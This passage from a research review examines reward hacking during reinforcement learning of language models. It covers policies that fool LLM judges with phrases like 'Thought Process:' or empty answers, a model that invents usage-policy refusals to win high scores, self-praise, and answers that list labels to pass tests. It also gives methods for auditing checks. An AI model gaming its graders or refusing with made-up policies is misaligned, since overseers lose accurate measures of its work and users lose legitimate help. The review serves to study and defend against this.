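| Without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

So the static rate didn't reflect a twofold improvement in resistance to attack, or show that one person with a simple tool could find a false pass in under half an hour. The final filter may have been harder to beat than these times suggest, because a text had to score below about 0.2% to pass it, compared with 5% in the attack rounds. Contractors tended to find borderline cases, such as a hint that a character's father had died earlier, but members of the research team, using the same tool with different strategies, still found texts with direct injuries.

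Nobody trained the story generator against the filter, so the experiment doesn't show what optimization would have found. Later work showed the same limit on hardening a check against known attacks. Gupta and Joshi report that after researchers retrained language-model judges to reject known trick strings, a fresh search found new ones with false-pass rates of 8.75% to 31%.

### How a policy differs from an attacker

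A policy can find a check's errors without intending to fool it and without access to its gradients or code. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks using only a classifier's final verdict can do as well as gradient attacks if they run for long enough, and a training run may collect millions of verdicts. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote deliberately faulty checks for mathematics answers and for tool calls (structured requests to other software). Random search through a pool of answer templates found a false pass within two tries in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for tool calls. The pool contained many templates designed to expose such faults, so a real policy would usually need more tries.

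An attacker also needs an error to occur only once, while a policy needs one that keeps producing reward. One defense that Tramèr and colleagues broke was partly random and misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until it was misclassified. A policy would learn little from such a random error.

Gradient attacks and training differ most in the kind of output they try. Gradient attacks often produce strings that a language model would almost never write, whereas a policy in training starts from fluent text and can change all of it. An attack may therefore find errors that training never reaches and miss others that training finds quickly.

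Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second problem in *Reward Under Attack*. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. For one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward for a whole solution was its lowest step score. They used gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the reward of eight flawed solutions. The search failed. The average reward fell from 0.658 with no added tokens to 0.437 with the best 100 tokens it found.

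They then trained a small language model on the same reward with GRPO. Within 100 steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The model answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistake, so its worst step gets a perfect score.

The gradient search could not have found this answer, because it only added tokens to flawed solutions and left the flawed steps in place. It also ended with a lower reward than it started with, which was itself a warning, since the search was meant to raise the reward. With a second reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the two tests agreed. The gradient search raised the reward from 0.237 to 0.954, and a policy trained against that model reached a reward above 0.8 with an accuracy of at most 4%. In these experiments, failing the gradient test was a good reason to expect trouble, but passing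 it did not rule trouble out. Both rewards were graded scores, but a pass/fail version would have had the same problem, since any threshold would have passed an answer with a perfect score.

### A procedure for probing a check

The following procedure draws on these results and on the earlier calculations.

1. **Sample the untrained policy many times per prompt.** Use the training prompts and the training temperature, and run the check on every output. The number of outputs should be comparable to the number that training will draw. A probe of 1,000 outputs has only a 1% chance of containing an error that occurs once in 100,000.
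2. **Add degenerate outputs.** Submit empty outputs, outputs cut off at several lengths, answers to a different prompt, copies of the prompt, and single harmless sentences. The untrained policy may rarely produce these, but they are easy to learn, and one that passes will often pass on every prompt.
3. **Decide which passes to label.** Experts can't read 100,000 outputs. Ray runs each output through a stricter check as well, and treats any output that only the original check passes as a possible false pass. These should get audit labels first. The developer should also label a random sample of the other passes, because the two checks may share an error. If the check is a gate, the passes with the highest second score need labels too, since training will reinforce them most.
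4. **Search outward from each false pass.** Rewrite it in different ways, resubmit the results, and keep the bad ones that pass. In Ray's experiments with faulty checks, one round of this raised the share of test outputs that only the faulty check passed to 100%, from between 51% and 89% depending on the task. Training repeats this kind of selection for hundreds of steps, so a single round is a weak imitation of it. A short trial run of reinforcement learning is a closer one. It would have exposed the one-sentence answer within 100 steps.
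5. **Test the search itself.** Plant a known flaw in a copy of the check and see whether the search finds it. If it doesn't, a clean result on the real check means little. More search should also find more errors, at least until it has found every kind within reach.
6. **Report the worst kind of output beside the average.** List each kind separately, with the number tried and the number that passed.

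A hypothetical report on 10,000 bad outputs shows why the last step matters:

| Kind of bad output | Tried | Passed | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wrong answers | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
| Cut off early | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Answer to a different prompt | 400 | 0 | probably below 0.75% |
| Empty | 100 | 0 | probably below 3% |
| One harmless sentence | 100 | 91 | 91% |
| All | 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% |

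The average is 1.4%, but a policy that learned to write one harmless sentence would pass 91% of the time. The average also depends on how many outputs of each kind the developer tried. With 10 harmless sentences instead of 100, the average would have been about 0.6%. If the report covers many kinds with few outputs each, the highest rate may be partly due to chance, so the developer should retest that kind on new outputs.

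The report should also give the share of outputs that the check could parse. Ray submitted 80 faulty tool calls to jsonschema, a widely used program that checks whether structured data has the required form. It accepted none of them, but it also failed to parse any of them, so this apparently perfect score doesn't measure how it would treat a parseable call with the wrong contents.

### Whether such audits predict what training does

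In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in a setting where they could calculate the true reward exactly. A set of rules allowed or blocked an action based on ten features of the situation, and a language model had to explain each decision by naming the features behind it. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out which features really mattered in each one. The researchers then made faulty versions of the exact reward and audited each one on prepared explanations, some accurate and some deliberately bad.

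Their main measure was *selection error*, the probability that the faulty reward scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. After the audit, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each reward. The model's true score before training was 0.731, on a scale where a perfect explanation gets 1.

| Reward used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
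|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Treats some related features as the same | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Ignores irrelevant extra features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Asks only whether the named features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

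Rows with two scores are from two separate runs. Rewards with a low selection error did little or no harm, and all those with an error above 0.1 left the model worse than it started. The audit also recorded whether each reward overestimated or underestimated the explanations on average. Two of the rewards that overestimated them had no penalty for naming extra features, and the model learned to pad its explanations. One explanation from late in training named eight features when three determined the decision. The reward that checked only the decision soon gave every output full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps taught the model nothing.

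The audit's prediction was also correct for a language-model judge that Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the policy to exploit. Early in training, the judge gave scores well above the true ones. But its selection error was only 0.090, and it slightly underestimated the quality of the audit's explanations. The trained model scored 0.865, about the same as the 0.871 average for training with the exact reward. This result comes from a single run with one judge.

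The size of the damage was harder to predict. In the original experiments, a reward that overestimated quality caused a loss of about 1.81 times the product of the selection error and the share of steps that taught the model something. On a second software setup, the multiplier was 0.565. If the selection error is 0.2 and 60% of steps teach the model something, the predicted loss is 0.22 with the first multiplier and 0.07 with the second. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it.

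For a pass/fail check on outputs that are simply good or bad, selection error is a familiar quantity in another form. Take one good output, which passes with probability t, and one bad output, which passes with probability f. The check prefers the bad one with probability f(1 − t), and the two tie with probability tf + (1 − t)(1 − f). Counting ties as half gives

$$f(1-t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[tf + (1-t)(1-f)\big] = \frac{1 - (t - f)}{2} = \frac{1-J}{2}$$

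Selection error is therefore equivalent to Youden's index J, which does not separate errors the policy can exploit from random ones. The arithmetic check that accepted anything containing "python" would have had a selection error close to zero on the untrained model's outputs, yet it ruined both models. The audit by Arunkumar and colleagues could detect the weakness to padding only because its probes included padded explanations.

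*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures each suspicious pattern separately. Before training against a language-model judge, it records how often the judge passes each pattern (the false-pass rate) and how often the starting policy produces it. In four runs, a rule blocked one of the patterns. Predictions recorded before training of which other pattern would take over were right in three of the four runs, while predictions from the false-pass rate alone were right in none. Four runs are very few, but the result fits the earlier finding that a policy can exploit an error only if it can reach it. The result also helps explain a case the paper recounts from earlier work, in which the policy never exploited a small judge that often failed static probes, but a more accurate judge built from the same model was exploited.

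Predicting when an exploit will take over is even harder. *SimHack* (2026) found that a policy that exploits the reward more often before training can still take much longer to reach the point where exploitation dominates. The paper argues that the whole training recipe matters, so forecasts should also use data from earlier runs.

For program tests, Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 16 samples per task that predicted where weak test suites would reward wrong code. But they suspect that static audits generally understate how often a policy will produce exploitable false passes. None of the 58 studies in their survey measured this directly.

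## What happens when a language model is the judge

Developers use a language model as the check when fixed rules can't assess the output, such as an essay or an answer that can be correct in many forms. The judge usually sees the question, the policy's output, and either a reference answer or a list of criteria, and it returns a verdict. Gupta and Joshi find that such judges mostly err by passing outputs they should reject. One judge they cite passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, while a rule-based checker on the same benchmark passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. By contrast, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, although the wrong answers in that test were artificial.

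If the first judge's errors were random, a developer could tolerate them. Its J is 0.50, so training would take roughly twice as many steps as with an error-free judge. The policy would still improve, even though wrong answers would make up 29% of passes on problems it solves half the time and 78% on problems it solves a tenth of the time.

A language-model judge's false-pass rate can rise as the model writing the answers gets stronger, as Iyengar also found with program tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers whose false-pass rate rose from 32% to 83% as the answering model got stronger.

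### Policies that stopped answering

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that unexpectedly went wrong. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is about ten times as large. The judge compared each output with a reference answer and replied yes or no. The run made one pass through 30,000 questions, with four outputs for each. During training, the outputs shrank sharply to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the reference model surged.

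Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only the words "Thought Process:". Most of the other outputs were a single sentence such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these outputs as correct.

The judge was accurate on ordinary answers, scoring 94.3% on VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that have a reference answer. But when Zhao and colleagues submitted "Thought process:" as the whole answer on five sets of test questions, the judge passed it 67% to 91% of the time. A model with 7 billion parameters would struggle to match that pass rate by solving the problems. Many solutions open with a phrase like this, so the policy probably only had to stop writing early to find the exploit.

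A single run can't show how often this happens, so *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) ran the same experiment ten times with different random seeds. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and the judge was Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each run lasted 500 steps on 500 MATH problems and produced 8,000 outputs. A run counted as collapsed if the judge passed at least 200 wrong outputs. Five of the ten runs on MATH collapsed, as did three of ten on GSM8K, even though the judge had passed only 0% to 2% of ordinary wrong answers in static tests.

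Across these 20 runs, 88% of the false passes were empty outputs. One GSM8K run supplied 43% of the false passes, so the 88% figure describes that run more than a typical one. Li, Wu and Liu also traced one MATH run. The policy wrote coherent solutions until step 149, and then its outputs became shorter. At step 167 it was repeating a fragment of code, and from step 169 its outputs were empty.

The judge passed 200 empty or nearly empty outputs in that run. If the policy wrote nothing from step 169 to the end, it produced about 5,300 empty outputs, and the judge passed only about 4% of them. An exploit doesn't have to pass often for a policy to stay with it, because once the policy stops attempting solutions, the group contains no correct answer to earn a higher reward.

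Li, Wu and Liu then repeated all 20 runs with a version of the judge that they had fine-tuned to reject a collection of short strings that fool judges. None of these runs collapsed.

| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs, MATH | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Collapsed runs, GSM8K | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average false passes per run, MATH | 655 | 42 |
| Average false passes per run, GSM8K | 665 | 27 |
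| Empty outputs passed, all runs | 11,594 | 74 |

The policy's accuracy on MATH was also higher with the hardened judge (19.0% vs. 15.4%), as measured by a rough automatic test that mainly looks for the reference answer somewhere in the output. Even with the hardened judge, outputs in two of the ten MATH runs shrank to an average of fewer than 30 words by the end, so the judge's false passes can't be the only reason outputs shrink in this setup.

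A larger policy exploited the original judge less. Three runs with Qwen2.5-7B had 96, 164 and 191 false passes, so none reached the threshold of 200 for a collapse. Changing the judge had a larger effect. With general-verifier, a small model trained to check answers, all five runs collapsed, and about half of the outputs in each were false passes. This judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. When an output broke off before reaching an answer, the judge filled one in while reasoning and then passed the output.

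### A fine-tuned judge that did worse in training

Fine-tuning a judge to agree more often with a trusted source can make it a worse reward. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a two-stage check. Fixed rules examined every answer first, and a judge model then reviewed the answers the rules rejected, to find correct ones written in unusual forms. An answer earned the reward if either stage accepted it. This setup rewards every wrong answer that the judge would accept, unlike a gate, which requires every check to pass.

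The first judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Using it raised the policy's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 with the rules alone to 57.3. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned this model on about 20,000 examples in which its verdict agreed with GPT-4o's. Its precision (the share of its passes that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that it passes) improved on average.

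| Judge behind the rules | Precision | Recall | Passes answers made of empty symbols | Best average score | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 55.0 | no |
| Original 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 57.3 | no |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 55.6 | from about step 450 |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 5.9% | 57.0 | no |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | not reported | no |

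The static false-pass rates did not predict the problem. The results for random guessing imply that roughly a tenth of the answers that reached the judge were correct. If so, the original model passed about 2.4% of the wrong answers in the training dataset, and the fine-tuned model passed about 2.9%.

The reward from the fine-tuned judge jumped at about step 450. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o assess the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint, and GPT-4o's scores fell steeply towards the end of the run. The policy was producing either a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text. The same thing happened at about step 400 on a second mathematics dataset and about step 200 on a set of science questions. The policy scored 36.4% on a hard part of GPQA before training and 35.9% after the science run, whereas training with the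 rules alone raised its score to 41.4%.

The table doesn't show that more accurate judges are easier to exploit, since the most accurate one, general-verifier, caused no trouble here. The comparison between the original and fine-tuned models is also flawed, because Huang and colleagues included the question in the fine-tuned judge's prompt but appear to have left it out of the original's. Zhao and colleagues found that including the question can greatly increase false passes.

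Huang and colleagues recommend judges like xVerify, which gives a verdict directly, over judges that write out their reasoning first. They suggest that written reasoning gives an output more opportunity to influence the verdict, which fits general-verifier's failure on unfinished answers. With xVerify, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o throughout the run. But the judges in the "Thought Process:" run and the ten-seed study also gave a direct yes or no, and policies exploited both, so xVerify's training probably matters more than its output format.

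### Grading against a list of criteria

For open-ended questions, developers often write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to each question. As in CARE, the reward is the share of criteria that the judge finds met, but here each criterion has a weight. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. For comparison, a panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers.

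Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had just started to pass and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

| Judge and subject | Wrong passes before training | Wrong fails before training | Wrong share of new passes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 10.3% | 6.8% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | rose from 63% to 75% |
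| Strong, medical | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The two columns of static errors are shares of all verdicts, since they and the rate of agreement add up to 100%. The false-pass rate, measured as a share of unmet criteria only, must therefore be higher. If answers failed half of the criteria, the weak judge's false-pass rate would be about 21% in medicine and 40% in science.

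Part of the rise under the weak judge might have occurred without any exploitation, because the judge's ordinary mistakes account for more of the new passes as the policy runs out of real improvements to make. But the weak judge's reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off, so the policy must have moved towards answers that the judge wrongly passes. The damage also appeared on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, where the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter one did.

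These policies' wrong passes had several causes, whereas the mathematics policies had settled on one trick. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong passes by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. These proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors. Inspecting individual outputs would therefore reveal much less than it would for a policy that writes "Thought Process:" every time.

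Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no second judge. They showed the policy the rubric and had it write answers, then measured how much less probable the same answers were when the policy couldn't see the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being told them. When the weak judge gave the reward, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

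A strong judge can't correct a poor rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that even when a policy was trained with the strong judge, models grading without a rubric preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate and less concise.

### Planted biases and how soon policies found them

Nobody knows all of a real judge's blind spots in advance, so in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known ones. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against the rubric, and a second copy added a bonus of 0.5 if it detected a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature's bonus on two datasets,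 VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions.

The policy exploited six of the eight biases, starting between step 68 and step 478. Wang and colleagues define the start as the point when the bonus had made the reward clearly diverge from the rubric score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. The policy never learned to exploit the blessings on VerInstruct or the layout on HealthBench, perhaps because these features are rare in answers to such prompts.

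To explain the timing, Wang and colleagues used outputs from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. They calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer contains the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

| Dataset | Lowest odds ratio | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | 0.53, began at step 478 | 0.86, step 301 | 1.09, step 116 |
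| HealthBench | 0.57, began at step 460 | 0.91, step 91 | 1.02, step 68 |

In both datasets, the features most closely associated with success spread first. The odds ratio has much the same role here as the conditional advantage in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, where phrases common in correct work spread as the policy improved.

Learning to praise its own answers was the slowest exploit on VerInstruct, and it did the most harm. On an instruction-following benchmark, the untrained model scored 31.7 and a policy trained without any planted bias scored 33.3. Policies that exploited the words or the layout scored 27.3, and the self-praising policy scored 23.7. This again resembles the arithmetic experiments, where the triggers that accompanied wrong answers caused the collapses. Each setting had only one run, so the exact steps could easily differ in a repeat.

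Once exploitation began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in five of the six runs. The exception was the layout on VerInstruct, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when prompted to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. It scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score directly. Others wrote out their reasoning first, and had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores. Because the judges gave scores rather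 than pass/fail verdicts, the paper reports how closely they agreed with gpt-oss-120b, not a false-pass rate. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well.

The two kinds of judge had very different effects in training, which lasted up to 1,200 steps. At every judge size, policies trained with the direct judges got higher and higher scores from those judges while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Policies trained with the reasoning judges reached very high scores from gpt-oss-120b too, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have considered the training a success.

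Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, learned to refuse requests by claiming they broke a usage policy, which it made up to suit each request. It ended its responses with an assessment stating that the refusal was appropriate. These responses fooled gpt-oss-120b and also GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. On that benchmark, the trained Llama model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini-2.0-flash and ranked above much stronger models. The judges' instructions already included a rule against outputs designed to get high scores.

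The policies were now exploiting the large judge, which was supposed to expose exploitation of the small one. This probably happened because the reasoning judges imitated gpt-oss-120b closely enough to acquire its blind spots. Liu and colleagues found that the policies scored this highly only when the judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Both deceived evaluators come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show whether another company's judge would have caught the refusals.

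The other studies also rely on language models to judge which answers are correct. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, which exposed the braces and the meaningless text. But Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o passed "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a full answer to 54% of GSM8K questions. If a policy had learned to answer with only that sentence, GPT-4o might have missed much of the failure. Reading a few dozen outputs would have been a better safeguard.

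### What predicts exploitation

Low benchmark accuracy suggests that a judge is a poor choice for training, but high accuracy doesn't show that it is reliable. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. The rubric results fit this pattern, since the weak judge agreed with the panel on 76% to 83% of verdicts and the strong one on 92%. But the judge that passed "Thought Process:" had 94.3% accuracy.

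Zhao and colleagues measured how often various judges pass ten answers with no content, such as a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". The table shows each judge's average pass rate for these answers over five sets of questions, beside its accuracy on VerifyBench.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Passes answers with no content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B, trained as a judge) | 95.0% | 1.1% |
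| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% |
| general-verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% |

Neither a judge's accuracy nor its size reliably predicts how often it passes empty answers. Among the five judges with an accuracy between 94% and 96%, that rate ranges from 1% to 67%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model had the lowest rate but was useless as a judge. The rate then rose with size, fell at 7 to 14 billion parameters, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. When they removed the question from the prompt, the 72-billion-parameter judge's rate fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on MATH, but only from 62%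 to 50% on open-ended reasoning questions.

In an apparent contradiction, Huang and colleagues found that the same 72-billion-parameter model passed only 0.4% of answers made of empty symbols. The prompt may also explain this difference. Their prompt told the judge to reject nonsensical answers, and the version of it for judges without special training left out the question. A static rate therefore applies to a model together with its prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt has to measure the rate again.

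Testing a judge with deliberate attacks can overstate or understate the risk that a policy will exploit it in training. Li, Wu and Liu collected short strings that fooled general-purpose models and submitted them to other judges in place of an answer. On MATH, at least one string fooled Omni-Judge, a model trained to grade mathematics, on 99% of the problems, while none fooled general-verifier on any of them. In training, the policy never exploited Omni-Judge, because it never produced those strings and the judge rejected empty outputs. General-verifier, however, led to a collapse in all five runs.

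General-verifier also caused no visible exploitation in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Their policy was much larger and solved more problems, and the judge saw only the answers that fixed rules had already rejected. In the runs that collapsed, a very small policy often left its solutions unfinished, and those outputs went directly to the judge. Whether a policy exploits a judge thus depends on what the policy tends to write when it fails.

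## What happens when tests or fixed rules are the check

Fixed rules and test suites also make systematic mistakes, but the phrases that fool a language-model judge don't work on them. For example, "Thought Process:" doesn't match an answer key or pass a test.

### Rules that reject good answers and tests that accept bad code

In mathematics, answer-matching rules rarely pass a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi report that the rules tested by Huang and colleagues had a precision of at least 0.99. Their average recall was 0.86 to 0.93, so they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. In another study they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Most of these correct responses were in an unexpected language, format or notation.

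A checker's settings can greatly affect which correct answers it accepts. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent rewrites of the right answer. One checker also wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more, which is what a tolerance of 0.01% would produce. This error is probably mild, since accepting near misses within a range that narrow did not cause a collapse in the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues.

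False rejections do hurt training. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy trained with ordinary rules scored 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the researchers repaired the false rejections. A wrong answer key rejects the right answer and also rewards a particular wrong one. When researchers replaced 10% of the keys with wrong answers that the model had given, its average mathematics score fell by 1.5 points. It fell by 9.8 points when they replaced all of the keys.

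Test suites mostly err in the other direction, passing wrong programs because they try only a few inputs. Giving HumanEval 80 times as many tests lowered models' measured success by up to 29%. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes in open-source software, repeated attacks found a patch that passed despite being known to be wrong. A single attempt found one on 18.4%. These figures come from deliberate searches, and a policy may find far fewer gaps by chance. Adding tests can also introduce false rejections. When language models wrote new tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the tests rejected the known correct patch.

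Passing the tests also doesn't show where a solution came from. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, audited attempts at SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks. In 63% of its successful attempts, the model Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor hid each project's history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. A retrieved fix still provides working code, but counting it as a pass is an error when the aim is to train or measure programming skill.

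### Training against a leaky test suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how ordinary gaps in a test suite affect a policy. MBPP is a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of these problems. Half of the runs rewarded programs that passed the original, *leaky* tests, and the other half rewarded programs that passed the added, *hardened* tests. Everything else was the same. Each suite had five random seeds, and each run had 400 steps and no KL penalty. Zhang registered the main comparison before training, so the choice of measure could not depend on the results.

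The policies trained on the leaky suite earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than those trained on the hardened suite. Zhang then tested both sets on 292 problems kept out of training, using the added tests throughout. The hardened suite's policies scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points would be acceptable.

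This offers limited reassurance, because training with either test suite improved the model only a little. Scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+. The data are consistent with a loss of up to about 0.75 points, which would be roughly a third of the gain from training.

### What the extra reward paid for

Zhang's counts imply that each run produced about 6,400 outputs, or 32,000 across the five runs with the leaky suite. Of these, 2,821 (8.8%) passed the original tests but failed the added ones, which is enough to account for the extra reward.

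A correct program can fail the added tests, so Zhang audited all 2,821 failures under written rules and estimated that 47.6% of the programs were wrong (95% confidence interval 36.4% to 60.5%). For most of the others, the added tests were at fault. Some tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem ruled out or expected a different convention. Other programs ran out of time. The estimate started at 68.8% and fell as the audit uncovered more of these faults. About 4 of the 8.4 points of extra reward therefore went to programs with real bugs, which made up about 7% of the rewarded outputs. Counting every failure on the added tests as a false pass would have doubled that figure.

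A cheap audit before training predicted where the disputed programs would appear. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the added ones. Ranking the problems by this share gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the share of rewarded programs that failed the added tests in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match). On the 77 problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The pattern held for two other small models:

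| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between audit and training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Gap between flagged problems and the rest | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Share of disputed programs that were really wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

The Llama figure in the last row is less reliable, because Zhang audited that model's programs less thoroughly.

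The 16 samples were too few for the hardest problems. On one of these problems, only one sample passed the original tests. It also passed the added tests, so the problem scored zero in the audit. In training, more than half of the rewarded programs for that problem failed the added tests.

### Why the leaky suite's errors did not spread

Over the 400 steps, the share of rewarded programs that failed the added tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Zhang then ran the other two models for 800 steps with three new seeds each and again found no increase. A rise of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps would probably have been detectable in the DeepSeek runs. The Llama runs were less sensitive, with a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points over the whole run.

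The reward sometimes favored the disputed programs. In 12% to 14% of the groups where anything passed, every passing program was disputed, so these programs received all the positive advantage. But the policy had no single trick to learn. On the problem with the most persistent error, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. For 9 of the 11 most persistent errors, the typical wrong result was at least as common among the untrained models' disputed programs as among the trained models'. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors without teaching new ones, much as the ideal policy does when it raises the probability of all passing outputs equally.

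Another, simpler reason may be that an error passing on only one problem had very few chances to be reinforced. With 6,400 outputs spread over 250 problems, a run had only about 26 outputs per problem, or three groups of eight. The longer runs had about 51 per problem.

The result therefore applies to small models, short problems and short training runs. The policy also couldn't change the tests themselves.

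### Models that listed the answers

In other runs, a single trick worked on every task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles about trains in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each puzzle describes several trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The check applies the rule to the same trains and passes it if all the labels come out right. A model can therefore pass by listing the labels (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound, and so on) instead of finding a rule.

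To detect answers that list names instead of stating a rule, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails.

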